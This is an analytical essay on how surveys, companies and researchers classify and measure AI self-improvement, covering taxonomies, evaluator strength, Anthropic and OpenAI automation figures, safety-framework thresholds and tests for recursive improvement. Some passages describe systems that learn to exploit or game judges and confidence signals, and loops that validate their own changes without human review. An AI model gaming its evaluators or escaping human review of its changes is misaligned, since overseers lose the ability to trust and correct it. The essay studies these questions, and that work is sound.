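- Deployment-time self-evolution (393 papers): the system improves while in use, by revising answers, editing its harness or adjusting its weights for a particular query.
- Training-time self-iteration (340 papers): the system generates data or rewards that update its weights in a training phase.
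- Self-evaluation (318 papers): the thing that improves is the evaluator.
- Auto research (139 papers): the system does AI research, and other systems may benefit from the results.

The other 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. The first category includes some changes to weights, so someone who knows that a model's weights changed also has to know when they changed to choose a category.

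The next table applies the four sets of definitions to some common cases.

| Change | Gao and colleagues | Ren and colleagues | Chen, Wang and Qu | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent rewrites its standing instructions | Context | Scaffold | Deployment-time | Harness |
| A model trains on its own solutions | Model | Weights | Training-time | Model |
| An AI writes harder practice tasks for an agent | Model, under "experience" | A source of training signal | Training-time | Environment |
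| A reward model gets better at judging | Part of "how" | A source of training signal | Self-evaluation | Evolving feedback |
| An AI designs a better neural network for others to train | No clear place | No clear place | Auto research | Output |

The last row matters most to readers interested in successor models. The first two surveys describe an agent that changes itself, so their categories poorly fit an AI that designs a different model, as the agents searching for linear-attention designs did.

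### Where the feedback comes from and who checks it

Gao and colleagues use "when" to distinguish changes during a task from changes between tasks, and "where" to distinguish general assistants from specialists in fields such as coding or medicine. Their "how" covers learning from rewards, learning from good examples, and competition among a population of variants. They find that learning from examples usually needs the fewest trials but explores little, while populations explore widely but use a lot of computing power. They also present the three methods as successive stages, each a response to the limits of the one before. This sequence is hard to accept because, by their own account, John Holland had formalised genetic algorithms, the classic population method, by the 1970s.

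Liu and colleagues distinguish four kinds of feedback that drive improvement. Feedback is human-steered when people judge the results, environment-grounded when it comes directly from outcomes such as test results, and AI-facilitated when a model judges the results. It is evolving when the mechanism or criteria for judging also change as experience accumulates.

Chen, Wang and Qu instead sort agents by who validates an improvement, a property they call the degree of loop closure. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, the system generates the feedback automatically, but people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review.

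These two axes are easy to confuse. A coding agent might speed up a company's training code, with a test suite checking the change and an engineer approving it. The feedback is then environment-grounded, but there is still a human in the loop. Replacing the engineer with an automatic rule would close the loop without changing the source of the feedback.

Chen, Wang and Qu use "bounded self-refinement" for systems that improve against a fixed, outside evaluator, and "open-ended" recursive self-improvement for systems that also change the criteria or machinery of improvement. Nearly all the papers in their collection study the bounded kind, with a human on the loop. A-Evolve-Training was the closest published system to a closed loop that they found. People set its objective and range of options, but nobody intervened during the several weeks it ran the post-training of a model with 30 billion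 weights. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87, and came eighth out of about 4,000. During the run, it detected that its internal test scores were rising while its outside results were not, and changed its search to correct for this.

Chen, Wang and Qu acknowledge that neither axis records whether the objective is still worth pursuing. They also note that if a system improved its outputs, then its evaluator and then its research methods, it would occupy three separate cells of their grid, with nothing to show that it is one system developing over time.

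Liu and colleagues do try to describe a path of development. They arrange the research into seven milestones:

1. Refining an output within one task.
2. Training the foundation model, so that gains last in its weights.
3. Evolving the harness.
4. Building environments for agents to learn in.
5. Automating feedback.
6. Co-evolving agent and environment, so that each adapts to the other.
7. Approaching recursive self-improvement, where the improver itself changes.

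A system need not reach the milestones in order, since it can reach the seventh without ever building an environment. The milestones also combine the two axes. Most name a target of improvement, but the fifth concerns feedback and the sixth pairs two targets. Explorer-Zero, which composes tasks and trains an agent on them, appears under the sixth, although someone who looked only at the trained agent would place it under the second.

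Liu and colleagues' main finding is that a stronger agent is not necessarily a stronger improver. They list 51 benchmarks and test protocols, of which 29 test changes to the harness and eight test changes to the improver. This suggests that researchers have mostly tested the agent and not the improver.

### Does improvement follow the evaluator?

Chen, Wang and Qu rank evaluators from strongest to weakest:

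1. Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, which accept only valid results.
2. Execution feedback from tests, compilers and benchmarks. This is reliable but incomplete, since a program can pass every test and still be wrong.
3. Learned judges, such as reward models. Their own competence limits them, and a system can learn to exploit their mistakes.
4. Intrinsic signals, such as a model's confidence in its own answer. These are the cheapest and the easiest to game.

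They observe that the higher the evaluator ranks, the stronger the self-improvement that researchers have demonstrated, though they call this "a qualitative pattern", not "a measured law". FunSearch, which found new mathematical constructions, and AlphaEvolve, which found better algorithms for Google's computing systems, both relied on the top two kinds of evaluator.

They also describe the Mirror Loop study, an experiment at the bottom of the ranking. Models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback, and the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%. Adding a single verification step in the third round made it rise again. This is more informative than a comparison between unrelated papers because the experimenters changed the feedback themselves. But a revision can add new information without improving the work, so the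 experiment supports only part of the claim.

The pattern is plausible, but it could appear in the literature even if evaluators had less influence than it suggests. One reason is that it concerns demonstrated improvement. A proof checker makes it easy to show that a system has improved at mathematics, whereas an equally large improvement in essay writing might be impossible to show convincingly. Tasks with strong evaluators also have other features that could help an AI improve, such as the practically unlimited supply of practice problems in code and mathematics.

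Researchers' choice of topic adds to the difficulty. Chen, Wang and Qu suggest that researchers may prefer subjects with automatic checks that need few resources, because the experiments are quick and easy to publish. More attempts in those subjects would produce more successes, regardless of how much the evaluator contributed to each one.

Some of the studies the surveys cite fit the ranking poorly, because they show that a strong evaluator doesn't guarantee improvement and isn't always necessary for it. In one, a model's coding score rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, even though its reward came from a reliable check. In another, a model got better at writing code by training on its own samples without a verifier.

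The way Chen, Wang and Qu chose papers also limits what their collection can show. They found 871 papers by searching on seven themes, then added 379 on subjects the first searches had covered thinly, including evaluators. The large number of papers on self-evaluation therefore partly reflects a decision to look for them. Keyword rules sorted the papers by title and abstract, and one person corrected the mistakes. About 54 of the added papers were only marginally relevant but stayed in the counts. Chen, Wang and Qu disclose all this and released the full list of classifications so that others can check it. But they did not score the strength of each paper's evaluator or the size of its improvement, so nobody can calculate from the classifications how closely the two are related.

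The other three surveys are useful for finding out what kinds of system exist, but not for estimating how common each kind is. Gao et al. and Ren et al. start from definitions rather than a search procedure, and Liu et al. do not describe how they chose the roughly 500 works they cite.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) is more systematic. It searched titles and abstracts 12 times for "recursive self-improvement" and close variants, and found 173 records submitted up to 17 October 2026. It kept the 114 studies that had run an improvement loop, evaluated the result and claimed an improvement. Of these, 90 called their own system or loop recursive self-improvement. Explicit rules like these let a survey report what share of the studies has a given feature, but searching for a phrase misses similar systems that go by another name.

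Even a perfect count could not separate the effect of the evaluator from the effect of the task. Separating them would require running the same agent on the same tasks with the same budget under different evaluators, then measuring its improvement with an independent test.

### One system under four schemes

The Darwin Gödel Machine gets a different label in each survey. The table gives the surveys' own classifications, except for entries marked with an asterisk, which follow from a survey's definitions.

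| Survey | What changes | Feedback or method | Timing, human role or stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Prompts and single-agent architecture in one table; the codebase, including tools, in another | Population-based, with numerical feedback from outside | "Test-time"; between tasks* |
| Ren and colleagues | The full scaffold, with weights fixed* | Results of the agent's own runs* | No category |
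| Chen, Wang and Qu | The harness, under deployment-time self-evolution | Execution feedback* | Human on the loop or closed loop* |
| Liu and colleagues | The harness and the improver | Environment-grounded, with some AI-facilitated feedback* | Seventh milestone |

Some of these differences are only in wording. "Numerical feedback from outside", "execution feedback" and "environment-grounded" all refer to scores on coding benchmarks. The AI-facilitated part is the advice from OpenAI's o1 on what to change. Gao and colleagues have a category for feedback in words but list only numerical feedback for this system.

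Their two tables also differ on tools. One leaves the tool columns blank, and the other lists tools among the parts that change. The second is right because the system improved its own file-editing tool.

The system counts as "deployment-time" because its weights stayed fixed, and Chen, Wang and Qu limit the training-time category to systems whose weights change. The label is misleading here, since the system ran in an experiment and not in everyday use.

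Whether the loop is closed depends on what "deploy" means. If it means keeping a change after testing it, the system did that itself, and the loop looks closed. If it means releasing the finished agent for use outside the experiment, people still control that step, and the right label is human on the loop. The definition allows both readings, so a classification should state which one it uses.

The surveys' most important disagreement is over harness and improver. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent that fixes bugs also edits its successors' code, so one change can affect both jobs. Liu and colleagues have a separate category for the improver and record such a change under both harness and improver. The other three surveys have no such category among the parts of an agent, so they record it only as a scaffold or harness change. Ren and colleagues can also describe the overlap as a self-modification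 skill that the agent can improve, but this does not affect which of their two main categories applies.

Much of the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvement process stayed fixed, including the rule for choosing parents and the test for entering the archive. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work with images, places a system at level 2 if a fixed updater changes the agent, and at level 3, recursive self-improvement, if the updater changes too and the agent then uses the new one. It therefore places at level 2 several methods that others had described as recursive self-improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine would reach level 3 if the coding agent counts as part of the updater, because the improved agent makes later edits, but would stay at level 2 if "updater" means only the outer search procedure.

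### Chips, money and unpublished work

All four surveys focus on agents built around foundation models, and none has a category for chips. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* shows that one is easy to add. It represents a system as Sₜ = (Bₜ, Aₜ, θₜ), where B is the computing hardware and other infrastructure, A is the agent's memory, tools and other lasting material, and θ is the weights.

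The omission affects real cases such as AlphaEvolve, whose results included better scheduling for data centres and simpler circuits for AI chips. Chen, Wang and Qu classify it under auto research, and Liu and colleagues list what it changes as an output. Both labels are correct, but a reader could not tell from either that chip design was involved. That would be one of the first things to record in the three-loop scheme of software, chip technology and chip production.

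Spending has no category either. A company can get a better model by having an AI write better training data or by paying for ten times as much computing power, and either way the part that changes is the weights. Chen, Wang and Qu do suggest that money affects the research itself, with papers becoming scarcer as experiments become more expensive. Anyone with paid access to a model can study how it revises its answers, but training experiments need chips, and the most ambitious automated research needs the computing power of a large laboratory.

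Much of the most expensive work takes place inside companies that publish only part of what they do. Chen, Wang and Qu acknowledge that this hides the most advanced part of the range they are trying to map. The rarity of closed loops among their 1,250 papers is therefore weak evidence about how far the leading AI companies have closed their own loops.

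## Dividing the work of an AI company into stages and thresholds

Since June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to release figures on how their own staff use AI, making some of this hidden work public. Both companies sort their cases by the work that AI has taken over, rather than by the part of the system that changes.

### Anthropic's stages

Anthropic divides the work of building a leading model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next.

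Within each, Anthropic distinguishes three stages, modelled on how its employees gain responsibility. A junior engineer carries out a task someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken export button. A more experienced engineer receives a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and chooses the method. The most senior people choose the goal, such as what the team should build next quarter.

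In June 2026, Claude was further along in engineering than in research. It could take a vaguely specified engineering problem and find its own method. In research, it could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. People were still much better at choosing goals in both fields. Anthropic's customers divide the work with Claude in a similar way. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. In a typical session, people make most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude makes most of those about how to do it.

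The stages do not depend on the channel. An AI that chooses its own method is at the same stage whether it is improving a dataset, a scaffold or a training program.

### What Anthropic measures at each stage

The best-known measure for carrying out engineering tasks is Claude's share of merged code at Anthropic, which rose from the low single digits before Claude Code's release in February 2025 to above 80% in May 2026. Anthropic counts the lines in its production codebase that its records attribute to Claude. This probably understates the share, because the records have gaps and other programs generated some of the remaining lines automatically. Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimates included scripts and experimental code.

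Infobae reported in October 2026 that, according to an Anthropic securities filing, Claude made over 90% of code contributions in September. Anthropic may have counted differently in the filing, so the two figures don't reliably show how much Claude's share rose over the summer. Neither figure separates code for training models from code for products such as claude.ai.

To measure Claude's success rate, Anthropic sorts Claude Code sessions by difficulty, from trivial tasks to open-ended problems. A Claude model then judges whether the agent clearly did what the user wanted without corrections. The success rate on open-ended problems reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such problem, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about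 two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days.

These sessions are good evidence that Claude can choose a method, because the engineers did not supply one. But the success rate depends on which problems people hand over, and Anthropic warns that changes in the workload can shift it in the short term. The rate is also less certain because one Claude model graded another's work.

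In one test, Claude speeds up the training of a small model. Its average speedup rose from about threefold to fifty-two-fold in a year. The test measures how well Claude carries out research tasks. Anthropic sets the goal in advance, so Claude only has to rewrite the code, run it, time it and try again.

The April 2026 project on AI safety required more independence, since the agents designed their own experiments. They worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored the results by the share of a gap that they closed:

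(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the two in roughly a week. The Claude agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that there were nine agents.

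If the two researchers worked 40-hour weeks, the agents worked about ten times as many hours. That makes the comparison uneven, although an agent-hour cost only about $22.50. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in its products.

Anthropic reports no direct measure of how well Claude chooses goals. It comes closest with a test of research judgement, based on real sessions from January to March 2026:

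1. Anthropic found 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude took a detour that set the session back.
2. It showed various Claude models only the work before the detour and asked each what it would do next.
3. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

Anthropic first picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. On these, Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

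If one research decision in ten is a detour, then at these rates Claude would have the better suggestion in 0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20% ≈ 24% of cases. The real proportion of detours is unknown, so the test cannot show whether Claude's judgement is better than a researcher's overall. It does show improvement between models, because they all faced the same moments. A researcher had already decided what each session was about, so the test measures the choice of method more than the choice of goal.

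### The share of work that Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* later proposed a more general measure, covering how much of AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. The first part includes the estimate that Claude led 26% of that research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models rated whether Claude could complete most of each task, but the company plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures.

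Ratings like these require a list of tasks, and Epoch AI has published one. It groups more than sixty tasks into six categories and rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both drawn on this work. Epoch AI calls the list a first attempt and has asked readers to point out missing tasks.

A single percentage loses much of the detail in such a list. If Claude goes from doing a tenth of a task to doing nearly half, the share of tasks it leads stays the same. The share then jumps if several tasks pass the halfway point together, so part of the rise from under 1% to 26% may reflect gradual progress that had not counted before.

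Another problem, raised by a reader on Redwood Research's blog, is that measures of AI's share of the work ignore how AI changes what work a company does. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, and Anthropic cites the fixes as work that would not otherwise have been done. Such work can raise Claude's share of the total without replacing any work that people used to do.

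### OpenAI's intern and researcher

OpenAI describes its progress with job titles and dates. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, thought it plausible that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal, a research intern. It meant a system that works "under human direction" on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled person a few days. In Anthropic's terms, this is mostly the stage of carrying out a task.

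OpenAI's evidence fits this modest definition reasonably well. According to an AI classifier, its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Such interventions are compatible with working "under human direction", but the tasks are shorter than the few days the definition mentions. OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and judged the result, so its announcement is weaker evidence than an outside test would be.

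The second goal is less clear. OpenAI wants an automated researcher that works under human supervision. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this researcher as a system that could set its own research questions. A system could meet the first description while people still chose every question, so anyone who checks the goal in March 2028 will need to know which description applies.

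OpenAI also reports how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. Running time is an input, so an agent that spends eight hours on a bad idea still adds a full agent-workday. Kahn's article nonetheless opens by calling the figure three days of "research output". eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* more carefully interprets it as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace.

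*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. This figure covers interactive agents across the whole company, whereas OpenAI's covers its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The two figures therefore don't show that Anthropic is twice as automated as OpenAI.

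OpenAI divides research into six phases taken from Epoch AI's list: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. It sorts the agents' output tokens, the small pieces of text a model produces, into these phases. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, the agents were producing more of every kind of output, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the total.

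Counting tokens probably makes planning look smaller than it is. A decision to abandon a project may take one sentence, while the code for a minor experiment may take thousands of lines. But OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. This agrees with Anthropic's account of who chooses the goals.

### From more work to faster progress

None of these figures directly measures how much faster AI is improving, and the code figures show this most clearly. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The third-quarter figure was over 45 times the 2024 level, according to Infobae's report on the filing. If these figures measure the same thing, code per engineer grew more than fivefold from one quarter to the next, but it is very unlikely that research grew that much.

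Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, worked out what an eightfold increase in lines of code might imply. If each line is as useful and as concise as before, coding agents more than double a researcher's total output in all of Kwa's models. The exact figure depends on how code and other work combine. If research needs them in fixed proportions, eight times the useful code means eight times the research. If output equals √(code × other work) and other work stays constant, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

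Kwa's assumption about quality may be wrong. In an October 2025 post, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce very low-value code. Anthropic also says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

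Companies can survey staff instead of counting lines of code, but the answers can be inaccurate. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

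A company whose staff produce four times as much does not necessarily develop AI four times as fast. Anthropic observed a fourfold productivity gain in a survey and estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain about ten times larger. If these gains mean that staff work that many times faster, they would have to work about 40 times as fast to double progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions the estimate on this reading and gives a rough guess of five times instead. The same survey result could therefore mean that progress had nearly doubled or that it had barely changed.

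Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic applies to its own organisation, explains why large gains in one kind of work can have limited effects. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. For example, if AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, the total speed-up is 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. It cannot exceed 5, however fast that 80% becomes.

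Anthropic has already run into this limit, because people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

Computing power can also be a bottleneck, though a classification of jobs can easily overlook it. A researcher may design an experiment in minutes with Claude's help and then wait days for chips to run it. OpenAI found that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but its supply of computing power had also grown, so agents may explain only part of the increase. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

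The company figures also leave out most work done elsewhere. If a supplier uses AI to build better training environments, or a chip designer uses it to improve the next chip, the AI company's models may improve while the share of its own work that is automated stays the same. The faster progress would then seem to come from the company's own researchers or from more spending. Tracking every channel would require similar figures from suppliers, including chip designers.

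### Thresholds in the safety frameworks

AI companies also classify AI research ability in their safety frameworks, which set out what abilities would make a model dangerous and what precautions should follow. The table closely paraphrases the AI research thresholds in the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The companies revise these documents, so anyone who claims that a model has crossed a threshold should specify which version they mean.

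| Framework | Lower or earlier threshold | Higher or separate threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High": the model has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | "Critical": a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | High: stronger security. Critical: a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
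| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Acceleration: use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Automation: the model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Stronger security, and a documented safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | The model can do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | "Dramatic acceleration": two years of progress at the average 2018–2024 rate in one year | Lower: stronger security and a case that Anthropic has dealt with the risks of misaligned goals. Higher: stronger security still |

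Some of these thresholds describe what a model can do, and others describe how fast AI is improving. A company can test a model's abilities before putting it to work, but detecting a speedup in progress usually takes longer, and by then the model may have been helping with research for months. OpenAI's "Critical" level includes both kinds of threshold, and meeting either one is enough to reach it.

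A model could also meet one kind of threshold without meeting the other. It might double the speed of AI progress by writing code for people while still being unable to replace any of them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objected that the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report could miss a large acceleration that came before full automation.

Anthropic rewrote its policy that month and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, but it kept a threshold for dramatic acceleration. It checks for this partly by tracking whether scores on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rise more steeply over time. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card, points out that the slope reflects the work that went into building a model, while the model's own contribution to research appears only in later models. The slope also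 doesn't show what caused a change. Anthropic saw it bend upwards and attributed this to advances by human researchers.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up the company's research, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR, which reviewed the report with access to private data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold itself seemed to have been crossed, in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards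 Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

The disagreement arises partly because a threshold turns a continuous process into a yes-or-no category. Research that goes 1.9 times as fast as before is almost the same as research that goes 2.1 times as fast, but a threshold of 2 puts them in different categories. The measurements are also far too rough to tell them apart. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

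A threshold is still useful because a company has to decide at some point whether to tighten its security or stop. But for classifying a claim about AI improvement, the estimate and its range are much more informative than whether the company has declared a threshold crossed.

Crossing a threshold may also slow research less than expected, because a restriction on one model can leave a company's overall research effort almost unchanged. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted its GPT-6 Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that it might have "critical" abilities in a different category, cybersecurity. Over the following week, the computing power that OpenAI gave to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but other models received 17.2% more, which made up for about 85% of the fall. OpenAI began releasing Astra weeks later.

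Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants governments and outside auditors to make frameworks like these mandatory, Kahn reports. He has also proposed limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Companies would agree on a series of loss levels and commit not to pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

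Loss is a continuous measure, so outsiders could see how close a company was to the next limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer welcomed the idea and published the company's loss curve, but cautioned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so an AI could greatly improve a model's post-training or scaffold without bringing the company closer to the limit.

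## Testing whether an improvement is recursive

Anthropic and OpenAI report how much of their research AI does and how much faster the research goes. These figures do not show whether AI's improvements to AI are recursive, meaning that they have made it better at making further improvements. Testing this requires comparing the old and new ways of making improvements on equal terms.

### Yampolskiy's three classes

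Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, divided software that changes itself into three classes:

- **Self-modification** changes the code without making it work better. Some computer viruses rewrite themselves in this way to escape detection.
- **Self-improvement**, or weak self-improvement, makes a program better at its task, but the basic algorithm usually stays the same. A genetic algorithm, for example, tries variations on a program's settings and keeps the best. The gains usually shrink as the easy ones run out.
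- **Recursive self-improvement**, or strong self-improvement, means that the system also "gets better at getting better". Each version has to be better than the original at producing later versions.

In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software in the recursive class. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) restates his classes and calls the weak one "weak RSI". That label is misleading because, by the paper's own account, the improvement mechanism in a weak system has not improved.

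Yampolskiy did not count buying extra hardware as recursive self-improvement, so he excluded the purchase of server time, which Yudkowsky counted. More memory makes almost any program work better, but it does not make the program better at improving itself. A system that designed a faster type of memory could qualify.

He also described a program that speeds up other programs and is then applied to its own code. It might speed itself up by 20% the first time and 3% the second, and soon stop improving altogether, even though it is improving the thing that does the improving. Yampolskiy required true RSI to produce improvements that keep coming and get larger. Most of the tests that researchers proposed in 2026 are less demanding. A system passes if its revised improver beats the old one, so it could pass and still level off.

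### The learner and the improver

Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, wrote about robots, but their way of separating the learner from the improver works for other systems too. The learner, x, is whatever does the tasks, including its weights, skills and memories. The improver, φ, consists of the procedures that select experience, judge it, and produce and accept updates. Two equations describe round t:

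xₜ₊₁ = U(xₜ, Dₜ; φₜ)

φₜ₊₁ = R(φₜ, xₜ, Dₜ)

D is the experience available in that round. U is the operation the improver uses to update the learner, and R is the operation that revises the improver.

Suppose a robot keeps dropping cups. Retraining on its failed grasps changes the learner. If the robot also detects that its data contain few examples of slipping, and collects more of them from then on, it changes the improver too. The process becomes recursive when the revised φ enters the equation for x and controls the next update. R doesn't have to change. For example, a system that rewrites its own reward code and then trains on the new rewards is recursive in this sense even if the program that does the rewriting stays the same.

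The same component can be part of the learner or the improver, depending on how it is used. A model that predicts what happens when a robot's gripper closes is part of the learner if the robot uses it to plan a grasp, and part of the improver if it generates practice data.

Han and colleagues grade claims by four levels of evidence. The examples here continue the case of the cups.

| Level | Claim | What the robot would have to show |
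|---|---|---|
| L0 | Change within one task | It adjusts its grip during an attempt, and the adjustment disappears when the task resets |
| L1 | Lasting gain | It drops fewer cups in later, separate attempts |
| L2 | Inherited change to the improver | It revised how it collects data, and later training used the revision |
| L3 | Verified improver gain | From the same start and with the same resources, the revised way of collecting data leads to larger gains on an independent test |

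Even a robot with an excellent improver stays at L2 until someone runs the comparison. A robot can also reach L2 with a revision that makes its later training worse, because L2 requires only that the revision lasts and later training uses it.

In September 2026, Duan and colleagues made almost the same distinction within the highest of their five levels of autonomy. As *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes it, recursion is "structural" when later rounds inherit and use a changed improvement mechanism. It is "effective" when the change also produces better successors, as judged by an independent assessment on comparable budgets. Structural and effective recursion need different kinds of evidence. If an agent rewrites the instructions it follows when editing its own code, version records can show that the next edit used the new instructions, but not that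 the edit was better as a result.

### An example with three scores

Suppose an agent scores 40 on a test, 50 after one round of improvement and 56 after another. The agent has improved, but an unchanged improver could have produced both gains. The smaller second gain does not show that the improver got worse either, since points often get harder to gain as the score rises.

Now suppose the agent has revised its improver, and someone wants to know whether the revision helped. They make two copies of the agent that scored 40. With the same budget, the old improver raises one copy's score to 50, and the new improver raises the other's to 56. The best score is 56 in both examples, but in this one the new improver accounts for 6 of the points, unless the difference is due to chance.

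Han and colleagues define the gain from an improver as G(φ) = J(x after φ has worked on it) − J(x₀), where J is the score on an independent test and x₀ is the shared starting learner. The quantity of interest is the average difference between the two gains:

ΔG = E[G(new) − G(old)]

In the example, this is 16 − 10 = 6. E is the average over repeated trials, different tasks and different starting learners. ΔG can be positive even when both improvers make the agent worse. If the old improver takes the agent from 40 to 30 and the new one takes it from 40 to 36, ΔG is still 6. Han and colleagues therefore also require the new improver's own gain to be positive.

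The improvers may need to be compared from more than one starting point. Suppose the agent that scored 50 reaches 57 with the old improver but only 56 with the new one. The new improver would then be better for weak agents but slightly worse for stronger ones, which a single comparison would have missed.

### What the comparison has to control

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists extra resources and a better starting state as things that could be mistaken for a better improver. To rule out a better starting state, both copies of the learner need to start with the same weights, memories, skills and tools. Experimenters replace the improver's own code and notes along with the improver. If one component is both learner and improver, they have to state which of its functions they are replacing.

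**Equal budgets** are harder to arrange, because a saving in one resource can hide spending on another. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) compared two ways of repairing small logic programs. One submitted every candidate to a checker in order. The other remembered the checker's counterexamples and skipped candidates that conflicted with them. In the largest test, the second method cut the average number of checks from 1,094 to about 10. But it still had to examine the skipped candidates itself, so it saved far less computation than the drop in checks suggests. When both methods could run to the end, they repaired the same 2,187 programs, so the second searched faster but could not solve anything new.

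Han and colleagues recommend separate limits for computing power, robot time, human help and other resources. They also recommend reporting the resources used to find the new improver, including those used in failed attempts. An improver that saves a day on every run may not be worth having if it took a year of computing to find.

Data raise a similar problem. If both improvers receive the same data, the test cannot show whether one is better at collecting data. If each collects its own, the experimenters cannot tell whether the winner collected better data or learned more from the data it had. Han and colleagues suggest running both versions of the test.

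The improvers should stay fixed during the comparison. Otherwise the old one might revise itself and catch up, and the comparison would measure two changing processes instead of the effect of one revision. Letting the improvers keep revising themselves is also a legitimate experiment, but it measures how far each process can get.

Experimenters can test whether an improver has learned from its earlier work by **withholding retained knowledge**, running the same improver with and without it. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) requires that what a system retains from past repairs makes its next revision better, and that the improved improver then helps to produce its own next improvement. The comparison tests the first requirement.

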